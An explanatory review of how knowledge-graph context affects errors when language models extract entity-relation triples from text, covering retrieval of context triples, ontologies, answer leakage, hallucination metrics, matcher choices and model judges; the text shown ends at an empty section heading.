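# Does Knowledge-Graph Context Reduce Errors in Information Extraction by Language Models?

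## What it means to ground extraction in a knowledge graph

Information extraction turns text into structured data, most often a list of entities (people, companies, places, drugs) and the relations between them. Developers increasingly use large language models for this work because they need only a written instruction, whereas earlier systems needed thousands of labelled examples. But the models miss facts, mix up entities that share a name, and add facts that the text does not state. A common remedy is to ground the output in a knowledge graph, which is a store of facts about entities, either by adding material from the graph to the prompt or by checking the output against the graph afterwards.

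The sentence "Novartis completed its purchase of Chiron in 2006" can illustrate how grounding works and where it can go wrong. The sentence is true. Novartis is a Swiss drug company, and Chiron was a Californian biotechnology firm. In a press release, Novartis (2006) set the merger for 20 April of that year, at 48 dollars for each share it did not already own.

### From a sentence to triples

Extractors usually output triples, each of which states one fact as a subject, a relation and an object. An extractor should produce (Novartis, acquired, Chiron) from the example sentence. A triple has no slot for the year of the acquisition, so many systems attach it as a qualifier, which is a note on the triple.

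Papaluca, Krefl and colleagues (2023) give a typical prompt in *Zero- and Few-Shots Knowledge Graph Triplet Extraction with Large Language Models*. It contains an instruction to extract up to a certain number of triples in the form (subject, predicate, object), followed by two short texts with their triples already extracted, and then the sentence to process. The model then writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

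Their formal definition of the task is stricter than what this procedure enforces. A sentence is a sequence of tokens t₁, t₂, …, t_N. The subject and the object are each a run of consecutive tokens from the sentence, and the relation between them is one of a fixed set of types. Under this definition, "Emeryville", the Californian city where Chiron had its headquarters, cannot be the object of any triple from the example sentence, because the word does not occur in it. But a language model that generates text can output any word. Its answer depends on the sentence, the rest of the prompt, and its parametric knowledge, meaning what it learned in training.

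Older systems split the work into separate steps, which Ringwald, Gandon and colleagues (2025) describe in *A systematic review of relation extraction task since the emergence of Transformers*. Mention detection finds the spans "Novartis" and "Chiron". Relation classification decides which type of relation the text expresses between them. In closed extraction, that type comes from a fixed list. Open extraction takes the relation from the wording of the text, which here might give (Novartis, completed its purchase of, Chiron). A language model can do all of this in a single answer. In *Are Large Language Models Effective Knowledge Graph Constructors?*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, without giving them a list of relations or worked examples, and still found little invented content.

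### Nodes, names and rules

A knowledge graph stores many triples, with entities as nodes and relations as labelled links between them. Wikidata and DBpedia are large public examples. Each entity has a unique identifier and one or more labels, which other entities may share. The label "Chiron", for example, belongs to the company, a centaur in Greek mythology, a minor planet, a sports car and a South Korean missile.

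Entity linking matches a name in a text to the one graph entry it refers to. Ringwald and colleagues illustrate it with "Paris is beautiful in spring". The candidates include the French capital, a town in Texas and Paris Hilton, and the absence of "Hilton" nearby favours the capital. In the example sentence, "Novartis" and "purchase" show that the name refers to a company rather than the centaur.

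The graph also has an ontology (some authors write "schema"), which lists the entity types, the relation types, and which entity types each relation can connect. If "acquired" can only connect a company to a company, then (Novartis, acquired, 2060 Chiron) violates the ontology, because 2060 Chiron is a minor planet.

### From graph features to graph text

Ringwald and colleagues trace relation extraction back to a 1992 conference and a system called Fastus. Rule-based systems gave way to statistical learning and then to neural networks, which learned from sentences that people or programs had labelled with the right triples. Papaluca and colleagues point out that a model trained this way is restricted to the entities and relations in its training data, and that new labelled data is expensive.

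Researchers first used graphs in this work by building them into the model itself. *LLMs+Graphs* (Khan, Sun and Huang, 2026) names K-BERT and KEPLER as models that combine graph embeddings with the meaning of text. K-BERT inserted triples into the sentence before encoding it, while KEPLER trained a single encoder on text and graph facts together. *GraphMERT* (2025) still takes this approach, building relations into a text encoder with graph attention, a mechanism that lets linked nodes influence one another's representations. Its argument against prompting relies on older encoder-only models that fill in blanks. Given "John Lennon plays instrument" and a blank, such a model offered "here", "there" and "onstage".

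Large language models made it possible to supply the graph's facts in the prompt instead of building them into the network. A developer can now replace or correct the graph without retraining anything. The drawback is that the model receives these facts as ordinary text, in the same prompt as the sentence it is supposed to read.

### Retrieved triples

The most direct way to use a graph is to fetch triples that seem relevant to the sentence and give them to the model. This is a form of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the practice of fetching material and adding it to a prompt. Papaluca and colleagues use this approach.

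1. Before extraction starts, the system writes each triple in the graph as a string and runs it through MiniLM, a small sentence encoder. The encoder turns a text into a vector, a list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. An index stores one vector for each triple.
2. When a sentence arrives, the same encoder turns it into a vector too.
3. The system compares the sentence's vector u with each stored vector v by cosine similarity, cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|). The value approaches 1 as the two vectors come to point in the same direction.
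4. It takes the k triples with the highest values, and from these keeps at most two for each type of relation, so that one relation does not crowd out the rest. The main experiments use k = 5.
5. It writes the remaining triples into the prompt under the heading "Context Triplets", and the model extracts.

Here is how that might go for the example sentence, with a very small graph and invented similarity values.

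| Triple in the graph | Similarity | In the prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| (Novartis, acquired, Chiron Corporation) | 0.84 | Yes |
| (Chiron Corporation, founded by, William Rutter) | 0.61 | Yes |
| (Chiron Corporation, founded by, Edward Penhoet) | 0.60 | Yes |
| (Chiron Corporation, founded by, Pablo Valenzuela) | 0.58 | No, two "founded by" triples are in already |
| (Chiron Corporation, headquarters, Emeryville) | 0.57 | Yes |
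| (2060 Chiron, discovered by, Charles Kowal) | 0.41 | No, outside the top five |

The retrieved triples can legitimately help by showing the model that the graph uses "Chiron Corporation" for the company and "acquired" for the relation, which makes its output more likely to fit what the graph already holds. They do not determine which Chiron the sentence refers to, because the procedure compares whole strings and has no linking step. With k = 6, the prompt would also include the minor planet. A system can avoid this by first linking the name to a node and then retrieving the triples attached to that node.

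The top row poses a different problem because it is the triple the model should extract, and a model could copy it without reading the sentence. This problem, called answer leakage, is a real possibility in the set-up of Papaluca and colleagues. They built their graph from the training and validation portions of the datasets on which they tested, and found that the context often contained the right triple. They also tried retrieving whole examples, each a similar sentence together with its triples. Unlike a bare triple, such an example shows the model which wording goes with which relation.

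### Definitions and candidate entries

A graph can also supply descriptions of the things a name might refer to. *Select, Don't Train* (Polat, Daza and colleagues, 2026) uses these descriptions for entity linking. A retriever, which can be a keyword ranker, Wikipedia's own search or a trained encoder, fetches 16 candidate entries for a name. The prompt contains the text with the name marked and lists each candidate's ID, title and description. For "Chiron", the list would include the company, the centaur and the minor planet. The language model must answer with one ID or "None of the candidates".

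That last option applies when the entity is missing from the graph or when the retriever fails to find an entity that is there. Without a way to abstain, the model would have to pick a wrong entry in both cases.

Definitions can also help at an earlier stage, when a model is finding and classifying the names in a text. *On-the-fly Definition Augmentation of LLMs for Biomedical NER* (Munnangi, Feldman and colleagues, 2024) adds definitions of relevant concepts to the prompt as the model processes biomedical text, where specialised terms are known to cause difficulty.

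A description also contains facts, though. Any reasonable entry for Chiron the company would mention biotechnology, and probably Emeryville. These facts do no harm when the model may only return an ID, as in the prompt of Polat and colleagues. If the same prompt also asks for triples, the model can take them from the description as well as from the text.

### The ontology as an instruction

A prompt can contain the graph's rules without any of its facts. *Text2KGBench* (Mihindukulasooriya, Tiwari and colleagues, 2023) tests extraction in this setting. The system receives an ontology, some sentences and a few worked examples, and must extract only facts that fit the ontology, using its relation names. The benchmark's company ontology has 10 entity types and 28 relations.

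A large graph has too many relations to list in every prompt. *ODKE+* (Khorshidi, Nikfarjam et al., 2025) describes a system at Apple that covers 195 relations and selects a short extract of the ontology for each type of entity. For a page about a physician, the extract lists relations such as date of birth, occupation and spouse, each with a one-line description. It also states which qualifiers a relation may take (a marriage can have a start and an end) and which unit to use for a height. Similarly, an extract for companies could allow a date qualifier on "acquired", which would provide the missing place for "2006".

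The ontology has no entry for Emeryville, so the model cannot copy the city from it. But the ontology may have a relation called "headquarters", and a model that sees the empty slot may fill it from parametric knowledge. The wording of the instruction matters here. The prompt in *Frugal Knowledge Graph Construction with Local LLMs* (2026) supplies two entities and a closed list of relations, including headquarters_location, owned_by and parent_organization. It tells the model to choose exactly one, picking the closest and never answering "no relation". That works if a listed relation holds between the two entities. Given "Chiron" and "2006", the model would have to choose something like "inception" or "dissolved", and the example sentence states neither.

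### A check of the output

Finally, a system can use the graph after the model has answered. Khan and colleagues call the graph a refiner and validator in this role. A program can compare each triple with the ontology or with the facts in the graph, and many systems also compare it with the source text. These three comparisons catch different mistakes.

An ontology check would reject (Novartis, acquired, 2006), because a year is not a company. It would accept (Chiron, headquarters, Emeryville), which has a permitted relation and the right types. A check against the graph's facts would accept that triple too, since the graph contains it. The fact check can also fail when the graph is out of date. A graph last updated in 2005 would have no record of the acquisition, so a rule that accepts only known facts would reject the only new fact in the sentence.

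Only a comparison with the text shows that (Chiron, headquarters, Emeryville) is unsupported. In the Apple system, a second language model, which Khorshidi and colleagues call the Grounder, checks one triple at a time against the source page, and the system drops every triple the page doesn't support. *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (2026) has the extracting model quote a passage as evidence for each triple, and a string-matching program then looks for the passage in the document. A match shows that the passage exists, but not that it states the triple. A model could quote the example sentence word for word as evidence for the headquarters triple, and the program would still find a match.

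### True, but not in the text

The headquarters triple shows the central difficulty in grounding extraction. A graph entry that identifies Chiron as a biotechnology company in Emeryville helps the model avoid confusing it with the centaur. The location is correct, and Pharmaceutical Technology's *Novartis Creates New Vaccines Division Following Close of Chiron Deal* also places the company there. But the model may extract it from the graph entry even though the sentence does not state it.

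Whether the text supports a triple and whether the triple is true are therefore separate questions, and all four combinations occur.

| | True in the world | False in the world |
|---|---|---|
| **Stated in the text** | (Novartis, acquired, Chiron), from the example sentence | The same triple dated 2016, from a text that misprints the year |
| **Not stated in the text** | (Chiron, headquarters, Emeryville) | (Chiron, headquarters, Basel) |

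In extraction, "hallucination" mainly means an unsupported triple, which is one in any column of the bottom row. The wider literature on language models is less settled on the term. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) separates faithfulness errors, which depart from the given text, from factuality errors, which contradict the real world, and notes that the field's classifications overlap. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) notes that content absent from the source can still be accurate. The misprint shows why the difference matters. A faithful extractor reports 2016, but a model with the graph in its prompt may write 2006 without noting the change, giving the true year instead of the one in the document.

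For extraction, Mihindukulasooriya and colleagues say the system should treat only the facts in the sentence as true, whatever the model may have learned in training. They also allow facts that the sentence implies, so the line is not always sharp. A graph can easily supply facts that the sentence neither states nor implies. They used sentences that an automatic procedure had paired with Wikidata triples. It had paired "Welcome to Eltingville was written by Dorkin and Chuck Sheetz" with a triple naming Sheetz as the director. The triple is true, because Sheetz also directed the film, but a reader could not infer it from that sentence. The researchers removed such pairs by hand from a sample of the test data.

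A passage can also partly support a triple. *Traceable Context-Enriched Knowledge Graph Generation with Induced Schemas* (2026) judges the subject, relation and object of a triple separately and uses "hallucinated" only for an element with no basis in the cited passage. An element can instead be over-generalised, as in (Novartis, did business with, Chiron), or distorted, as in (Novartis, sold, Chiron).

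Even a true fact can be an extraction error, because extraction is often used to record what a particular document states. Someone who traces the headquarters triple back to its source will find no mention of Emeryville. The problem is worse when the output goes back into a graph. The Apple system ranks candidate facts partly by how often they appear across sources. If a similar pipeline also put graph facts into its prompts, a triple that the model copied from the graph would count as new evidence for itself, and an error already in the graph would gain support each time this happened.

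Designers mostly respond with an instruction. The Apple prompt tells the model to extract only facts that the passage explicitly mentions and not to retrieve any from memory. The prompt in *Weakness Localization Is Not Enough* (2026) tells it to judge from the source text only and add nothing else. Both instructions are clear enough when only the source text contains facts about the entities. Once the prompt also contains triples about Chiron, the model has to use them to work out which Chiron the sentence refers to, and then leave them out of its answer.

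## How extraction errors and hallucinations are counted

Researchers usually score an extractor by comparing its triples with a reference list that people prepared for the same text. Some also compare the triples with the text itself, or with the ontology. These comparisons can give different results, so a graph in the prompt may improve one score and worsen another. In *Iterative Zero-Shot LLM Prompting for Knowledge Graph Construction*, Carta, Piano and colleagues (2023) noted that the field had no standard measures and often no reference lists.

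### Precision, recall and F1

An invented passage reads, "Novartis completed its purchase of Chiron, a vaccine maker, in 2006. William Rutter, Edward Penhoet and Pablo Valenzuela had founded Chiron." An annotator might list five triples as the reference, and a model might return four.

| Reference | Model's output |
|---|---|
| (Novartis, acquired, Chiron) | (Novartis, acquired, Chiron) |
| (Chiron, founded by, William Rutter) | (Chiron, founded by, William Rutter) |
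| (Chiron, founded by, Edward Penhoet) | (Chiron, established by, Edward Penhoet) |
| (Chiron, founded by, Pablo Valenzuela) | – |
| (Chiron, product, vaccines) | – |
| – | (Chiron, headquarters, Emeryville) |

A human reader would accept "established by" for "founded by". Three of the model's four triples are then correct, so precision is 3/4 = 0.75. The model found three of the five reference triples, so recall is 3/5 = 0.60. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 2PR/(P + R) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35 = 0.67.

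The matcher is the rule that decides whether two triples count as the same. A matcher that compares strings would reject "established by", so for the same output, precision would fall to 2/4 = 0.50, recall to 2/5 = 0.40 and F1 to 0.44. The choice of matcher matters a great deal when testing graph context. With the graph's relation names in the prompt, the model would probably write "founded by", and F1 under string matching would rise from 0.44 to 0.67 even though the extracted facts were the same.

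### Conformance and hallucination in Text2KGBench

Precision does not distinguish an unsupported triple from an awkwardly worded one. Mihindukulasooriya and colleagues therefore added four measures for Text2KGBench, each calculated as a proportion of all the triples in the output.

- Ontology conformance is the share whose relation appears in the ontology's list. It does not check entity types, so (Chiron, founded by, 2006) conforms.
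- Relation hallucination is the share whose relation does not appear in that list. It always equals 1 minus ontology conformance.
- Subject hallucination is the share whose subject appears neither in the sentence nor among the ontology's concepts.
- Object hallucination applies the same test to the object.

The program reduces the words in subjects and objects to their stems before matching them, so "American" can match "America". It requires an exact match for relations.

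Suppose the ontology contains "acquired", "founded by", "product" and "headquarters". The output above then has a conformance of 3/4, a relation hallucination of 1/4, a subject hallucination of 0 and an object hallucination of 1/4. The relation hallucination comes from "established by", which is harmless. The headquarters triple counts as an error only in the object measure.

Vicuna-13B, an open model from 2023, made both kinds of error on the benchmark. It wrote "directed" where the ontology had "director", which counted as a conformance error. It also extracted San Francisco as a graphic novel's setting from a sentence that named only the novel and its author, which was an object hallucination. The measures also produced false positives. When a sentence contained "NATO" and the model wrote "North Atlantic Treaty Organization", the program counted a hallucinated subject.

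More seriously, these checks cannot detect a false relation between two names that both occur in the text. The false triple (Novartis, founded by, William Rutter) would pass all four. In one real case, Vicuna recorded the Venice Film Festival as an award that the film *Aparajito* had received, when the sentence named it as the place where the film won its awards. This weakness matters more when the prompt includes graph context. Suppose a sentence says only that Novartis and Chiron signed a research agreement, while the prompt contains the graph's triple (Novartis, acquired, Chiron). A model that copies the triple adds a fact the sentence doesn't support, but all three hallucination scores stay at zero.

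Precision on this benchmark can also miss unsupported triples. Mihindukulasooriya and colleagues score only the relations that occur in the reference, because reference lists are rarely complete. The invented passage has no reference triple about headquarters, so (Chiron, headquarters, Emeryville) would not affect precision.

High conformance is therefore weak evidence of accuracy. On the DBpedia half of the benchmark, Vicuna, a model now long out of date, reached a conformance of 0.93 but an F1 of only 0.30.

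### Missed facts

None of the four added measures registers a fact that the model failed to extract. Recall does, and Ghanem and Cruz (2025), in *Enhancing Knowledge Graph Construction*, also define a separate omission rate. They look for the shortest series of edits that would turn the output graph into the reference graph. This yields a list of n pairs, each matching a reference triple with an output triple or leaving one side empty. If h pairs have no reference triple and o pairs have no output triple, then

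hallucination rate = h/n and omission rate = o/n.

Of the six rows in the table above, one has no reference triple and two have no output triple. If the edits pair the triples as the table does, the hallucination rate is 1/6 (17%) and the omission rate is 2/6 (33%).

"Hallucination" here means any output that is not in the reference annotations. A fact that the passage states but the annotator missed would count as a hallucination, though it would not under Text2KGBench's subject and object measures. Hallucination rates from different papers can therefore measure different things.

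Ghanem and Cruz's results also show why a study should report both hallucination and omission rates. They tested Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, on the KELM-sub dataset. When the prompt included worked examples from a different dataset, the model's hallucination rate was 6.7% and its omission rate was 61.1%. With examples from KELM-sub, hallucination rose to 25.5% and omission fell to 32.4%, while triple F1 rose from 11 to 31 out of 100. Judged by hallucination alone, the better prompt looks almost four times worse. A graph-based filter can instead look better than it is, by discarding so many triples that few errors remain.

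### Free text scored through a graph

Some experiments on graph context produce a summary or an answer instead of triples. *GraphEval* (Sansford, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) scores such text by first turning it into triples. A language model, Claude 2 in the paper's tests, extracts the triples. An entailment model, which estimates whether one text follows from another, then gives the probability that each triple is inconsistent with the source document. If this probability is above 0.5 for any triple, the whole text counts as hallucinated, and the method reports which triples exceeded that threshold.

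Sansford and colleagues compared this with giving the entailment model the whole text at once. They tested three entailment models on three sets of summaries that people had already checked. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on consistent texts and the accuracy on inconsistent ones, for which guessing gives 50%. The graph step raised balanced accuracy by 6.2 points on average, with a standard error of 1.3. In the set with the shortest summaries, about 18 words each, the change ranged from −0.3 to +1.3 points. They suggest that short texts contain few facts to separate, and that details may get lost when the model builds the graph.

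GraphEval builds its graph from the text it evaluates, so the gain is in detecting errors and does not show that an external graph prevents them. The best combination reached only 79.6%. GraphEval also checks only what a text asserts, so an answer that leaves out half the relevant facts can pass.

Sansford and colleagues then corrected the flagged triples and used the same detector to count the successful corrections. They call these "believed corrected hallucinations" and recommend manual assessment, because a correction can pass the detector's check and still be wrong.

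### What "50% fewer errors" can mean

If graph context halves errors, the importance of that reduction depends on how many errors there were to begin with. In *A Tale of Two Graphs*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured the error rate of their system, which researches a question on the web and builds a knowledge graph from what it finds, using GPT-4.1 or GPT-5. They examined all 6,014 triples from the first round of extraction on 100 questions and classed 2.4% as anomalous. In 1.48% of the triples, the relation was connected to the evidence but not directly stated there. Another 0.65% had no grounding in the evidence, and 0.27% distorted the direction or meaning of a relation.

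| Starting error rate | Rate after halving | Absolute reduction | Errors avoided per 1,000 triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (invented) | 20% | 20 percentage points | 200 |
| 2.4% (all anomalies) | 1.2% | 1.2 points | 12 |
| 0.65% (no grounding) | 0.33% | 0.33 points | about 3 |

Every row shows a 50% reduction. The reduction in the last row may justify maintaining a graph for a medical database with millions of entries, but is unlikely to for a rough map of news coverage.

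Low base rates also make improvement hard to show. At 0.65%, a test set of 500 triples would contain about three ungrounded ones. Halving the rate would remove one or two, a difference that could easily happen by chance.

Error counts also depend on how many triples a system extracts. A system that extracts 1,000 triples with 24 errors has the same error rate as one that extracts 500 with 12, although the second makes "50% fewer errors". Shi and colleagues counted only faults in the triples their system extracted, so the 2.4% figure excludes any facts it missed.

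### How matchers go wrong

Strict matchers reject correct answers. An earlier benchmark, BenchIE, was designed to prevent this by listing every acceptable wording of each fact. *BenchIE^FL* (2024) re-examined 50 of its sentences and found that the list still missed at least one valid extraction in 26 of them. The reference also lacked a fact in 26 sentences and contained a false one in 15. When the reference lacks a fact, any matcher that checks extractions only against the reference counts a correct extraction of that fact as an error.

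Loose matchers, by contrast, miss some errors. *WiRe57* (2018) describes an older benchmark that did not penalise overlong extractions, so a trivial extractor could score well.

Most rules fall in between, and small details decide individual cases. *Understanding the Effect of Knowledge Graph Extraction Error on Downstream Graph Analyses* (2025) counts two names as a match if both are longer than ten characters and one contains the other. It also accepts abbreviations, and it pairs each extracted triple with at most one reference triple. The soft rule in *Ranked by the Matcher* (Hakim and Song, 2026) has no minimum length. It counts two names as a match if one contains the other or if they share at least half the words of the shorter name.

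The ten-character rule would reject "Chiron Corporation" as a match for "Chiron" because "Chiron" has only six letters. Hakim and Song's rule would accept the match, but it would also accept "2060 Chiron", the minor planet. A study using their rule could not show whether graph context had helped the model pick the right Chiron.

Similarity scores from a neural encoder can still miss errors. Ghanem and Cruz count two whole graphs as matching when their similarity exceeds 95%. In one of their examples, the reference graph gives Bristol as the headquarters of the company Mitie and the London Stock Exchange as the place where its shares trade. The output graph gives Bristol as the place of foundation, omits the stock exchange and adds the United Kingdom as the country of foundation. The two graphs scored 95.95%, so they counted as a match.

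### The audit of published scores

Hakim and Song measured how much such choices affect published results on extracting knowledge graphs from cyber threat reports, in which security firms describe attacks, malware and the groups behind them. They write the score as F1(Ŷ, Y; M), where Ŷ is the set of extracted triples, Y is the set of reference triples and M is the matching protocol. M consists of a test for whether an extracted triple equals a reference triple and a scope, which determines whether the program looks for a match only in the same document's reference triples or in those of the whole collection.

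Hakim and Song first tried to reconstruct the protocols of twelve published systems and benchmarks. Only five publications stated a rule that another researcher could reimplement. Three named a kind of similarity but did not specify the encoder or the threshold, and in the other four they found no rule. One person read the publications once and may have missed rules that appear only in released code.

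Next, they re-scored the output of ten systems on 50 shared reports under eight protocols. In 11 of the 45 pairs of systems, the one that scored higher under one protocol scored lower under another. GraphRAG, Microsoft's tool for building graphs from documents, scored 0.000 under exact matching and 0.414 when the protocol ignored the relation, because it writes relations in free text that almost never matches the reference word for word. Some of the 11 reversals may therefore come from applying exact matching to a system for which it is unsuitable. Even so, the ranking depended on the protocol, which most of the publications had not fully specified.

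The scores themselves were even less stable. Hakim and Song varied only the matcher on a fixed set of triples that GPT-4o had extracted from 149 reports. F1 was 0.16 under exact matching, 0.49 under their own soft rule and 0.70 under an embedding matcher with a threshold of 0.60. A rival system, CTI-Nexus, scored between 0.24 and 0.73, and higher than the GPT-4o triples under all seven protocols in this test. Another system, CTIKG, had a reported precision of 0.92 under its own rule, but 0.51 under the rule that Hakim and Song applied to both CTIKG and their own pipeline.

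These figures do not contradict the 2.4% reported by Shi and colleagues, who compared triples with the evidence, whereas the audit compared them with the annotators' list. GPT-4o's triples had a precision of about 0.53 under the soft rule, but the shortfall includes correct triples that the annotators had left out or worded differently, so it does not mean that 47% were unsupported.

The scope of matching had a smaller effect. When a program pools all documents before matching, a triple extracted from one report can be counted as correct because it appears in a different report's reference. On the audit's data, pooling inflated the number of correct triples by 6.4% and raised F1 by about 0.03. Hakim and Song found this fault in several public evaluation programs, including their own. It is a particular problem for tests of graph context, because a triple that the model copied from the graph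 into the wrong document could count as correct.

The soft rule also missed some real changes. In one test, a processing step replaced names with their standard forms, which changed 54 of 1,571 triples, but F1 stayed the same to four decimal places. More consistent naming is one of the main benefits a graph could bring, and soft matching can hide it. With exact matching, the improvement in naming can be mistaken for the model reading the text more accurately.

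Hakim and Song also warn about measuring how well a system conforms to its own ontology. The validation rules in their pipeline, CTIForge, enforce a table of permitted entity types. Scored against that table, 84% of CTIForge's triples were valid, compared with 56% for CTI-Nexus. Under STIX 2.1, a public vocabulary for threat data that neither system enforces, the figures were 71% and 57%, so half of CTIForge's 28-point lead came from the choice of ontology.

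### Models as judges

Hakim and Song tested how well ten mechanical matchers, including exact comparison, word overlap, embeddings and entailment, agree with people, using 378 verdicts on triples that three human reviewers had checked. Agreement ranged from 60% to 71%, and most disagreements were cases where a matcher rejected something the reviewers accepted. With 378 items, each figure is uncertain by about five points, so the ranking among the ten means little. A language model acting as judge had reached 86% agreement.

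The verdicts come from *GRID* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which used GPT-5.4 mini to score extraction from security articles. For precision, the judge checks extracted triples one at a time and accepts each if the article supports it or the reference contains an equivalent. For recall, it checks reference triples one at a time and counts each that the output captures. The prompt forbids outside knowledge. Otherwise, the judge might accept a correct triple about the location of Chiron's headquarters even if the text does not support it. The reviewers agreed with 154 of 191 precision verdicts (80.6%) and 171 of 187 recall verdicts (91.4%).

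Unlike the matchers, the judge had access to the article, so it could accept a correct triple that was missing from the reference. The reviewers also saw the judge's verdict when marking whether they agreed, which may have biased them in its favour. A fairer test would have reviewers decide before seeing the verdict.

Agreement rates also need to be compared with a baseline of always giving the same answer. The percentages that Huang and colleagues publish imply that the reviewers gave a negative answer for about 222 of the 378 items. A matcher that rejected everything would have agreed with them 59% of the time, almost as often as the worst mechanical matcher. On the recall items, a judge that always answered "missed" would have scored 79%, so 91% is only 12 percentage points above the baseline.

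The judge was too strict on precision. The reviewers overruled 28% of its rejections but only 12% of its acceptances. The judge rated 55% of the sampled triples correct, compared with 61% based on the reviewers' answers. This six-point bias would cancel out in a comparison of two conditions if it were the same in both. But graph context changes the wording of triples, and if the judge accepts the graph's wording more readily, the bias will differ between the conditions and look like an effect of the graph.

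Hakim and Song list other known biases of model judges, which tend to favour answers in a certain position, longer answers and their own output. The last bias could matter in the work of Huang and colleagues, who used GPT-5.3 Codex, a model from the same developer as the judge, to build training data for their extractors. The extractors may have learned patterns that the judge favours, though no test has shown this.

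A model judge's accuracy on one task is also a poor guide to its accuracy on another. Hakim and Song cite a 2025 study by Laskar and colleagues in which eight model judges scored below 50% accuracy on biomedical relation extraction, largely because the extracted relations followed no standard format. By contrast, *Knowledge Extraction on Semi-Structured Content* (2025) reports over 99% agreement between people and Llama 3.1 70B on 150 answers to questions. The judge compared these with known correct answers, which is a much easier task. For triples, the same study uses a program to pair extracted and reference triples one to one by spelling, and the model then decides whether the two triples in each pair mean the same thing.

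### What a trustworthy comparison reports

A study that claims fewer errors with graph context should report:

- The model and version, and a comparison condition with the same model, texts and instructions, in which only the graph material differs.
- How often answer leakage occurred.
- The standard for an error, which may be the source text, a reference list or the ontology.
- Unsupported triples and missed facts separately, together with the total number of triples extracted in each condition.
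- The error rates in both conditions, so that readers can work out the absolute reduction as well as the relative one.
- The matcher, in enough detail to reimplement: how it compares names and relations, whether it pairs triples one to one, and whether it stays within each document. Results under both a strict and a loose matcher show whether the effect is only a change of wording.
- Ontology conformance separately from accuracy, and whether one of the systems enforces the ontology used for scoring.
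- For a model judge, which texts it read and how often it agreed with people who had not seen its verdict, alongside the agreement that a constant answer would reach.
- The variation between repeated runs. Hakim and Song ran the same GPT-4o pipeline through two providers and obtained F1 scores 0.016 apart, about as large as the effect of the filter they were testing.

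## Which errors graph context can remove and which it can add

Graph context can help when an extractor needs information the sentence does not contain, such as which Chiron is meant or what the database calls a purchase. It helps less when the sentence contains everything needed and the model misreads it. In either case, the model may introduce errors by copying the added material into its answer. Whether errors fall overall therefore depends on which errors a model makes and how many.

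### Errors by cause

The sentence "Novartis completed its purchase of Chiron in 2006" could lead to any of these errors.

| Error | Example | What graph context can supply | What it can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous name | Chiron linked to the minor planet | Descriptions of the candidates | Facts about the wrong Chiron, if an earlier step chose the wrong node |
| Wrong type | Chiron listed as a person | The entity's type | A wrong type, if the graph has one |
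| Wrong relation label | (Novartis, partner of, Chiron) | Relation names, definitions and type rules | A listed label for a relation that fits none of them |
| Reversed direction | (Chiron, acquired, Novartis) | A type rule, but only if subject and object need different types | A reversed triple copied from the graph |
| Missed relation | No triple about the purchase | A relation to look for, or the missing triple itself | An invented value for an empty slot |
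| Unsupported addition | (Chiron, headquarters, Emeryville) | Little, except in a check afterwards | More facts to copy |

You, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *LA-RL*, give a rough idea of how common some of these errors are. They ran Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, on scientific text without training it for the task. A larger model, DeepSeek-V3, then compared the output with the reference and labelled the errors. Of 13,723 labels, 51% were missed relations, 23% wrong entity or relation types, 11% names cut too short or too long, 9% wrong relations between the right entities, 3% relations outside the permitted list, and 2% reversals. The scheme had no label for a name linked to the wrong entry, which graph context is well placed to fix, or for an unsupported triple, which is the error graph context is most likely to add.

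Graph context is poorly suited to fixing the missed relations, half of the total, because the text usually contains the evidence already. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (Christou and Tsoumakas, 2026) gives the example "After graduating from Northrop High School, Headley attended …", in which a small model found no relation between Headley and the school. An ontology entry for "educated at" might prompt a model to look for that relation. A graph triple stating where Headley studied would also correct the output, but it would leak the answer.

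Wrong types and labels are a better target for graph context. Christou and Tsoumakas point out that in CoNLL04, a benchmark with five relations, the types of the subject and object fully determine the relation. A lookup table from type pairs to relations scores 1.00 without a language model, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.93 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.92 from instructions alone. An ontology could supply that table. In *Frugal Knowledge Graph Construction with Local LLMs*, a model chose "notable work" instead of "place of birth" as the relation between Mozart and Salzburg. An ontology could also rule out this error, because a city is not a creative work.

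Type rules cannot distinguish between relations that connect the same types of entity. In another of Christou and Tsoumakas's examples, a passage describes a man's father and uncle as "two brothers", but a model labels them relatives instead of siblings. Both labels connect two people, so only a closer reading or a clearer definition would help. Type rules also miss many reversals. A rule that "acquired" must connect two companies would accept "Chiron acquired Novartis", even though Novartis was the buyer. *DocIE@XLLM25* (2025) found that swapped subjects and objects were a common error and reduced it without a graph, by having the model write each triple as a plain sentence and using a second prompt to check that the sentence matched the triple.

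Graph context supplies the information needed to resolve an ambiguous name if the system finds the right node. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026) checked 200 cases in which a pipeline had matched a name to an existing entry. The match was right in 98 of 100 cases where the name was identical to the entry's label, and in 91 of 100 where it was an alias. If a system retrieves facts from the matched node, a wrong match puts facts about the wrong entity in the prompt, which can cause further errors.

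### Names that suggest a relation

Unsupported additions predate language-model prompting. *Should We Rely on Entity Mentions for Relation Extraction?* (2022) found that extractors of the time often predicted the same relation from the two names alone as they did from the full sentence. *Entity or Relation Embeddings?* (2023) describes a model that, given a person and a place, frequently predicted that the person lived there, even when that was not in the text. A second model, which used a representation of the relation instead of the two entities, captured entity types poorly and in one case predicted "employee of" for an object that was not an organisation. A model that combined the two representations correctly predicted no relation in the person-and-place examples.

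*Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) notes that names carry both useful information about types and misleading associations. Graph context can strengthen both. Telling a model that Chiron is a company narrows the possible relations, but telling it that Novartis acquired Chiron suggests a specific relation, regardless of what the sentence states. *A Causal View of Entity Bias in (Large) Language Models* (2023) offers one way to keep only the useful information, which is to replace each name with a placeholder defined by a set of similar entities.

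Newer models can also assert too many relations. In *Enhancing Knowledge Entity Relation Extraction in Abstracts and Full-text Content* (2026), GPT-5 mini classified pairs of entities from the abstracts of language-processing papers. About 90% of the pairs had no relation, so always answering "no relation" would have been right about 90% of the time, but GPT-5 mini was right only 57% of the time. Averaged over the classes, its recall was 64% and its precision 21%. Graph context that suggests more ways two entities might be related is unlikely to help a model with this tendency.

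### When memory, text and graph disagree

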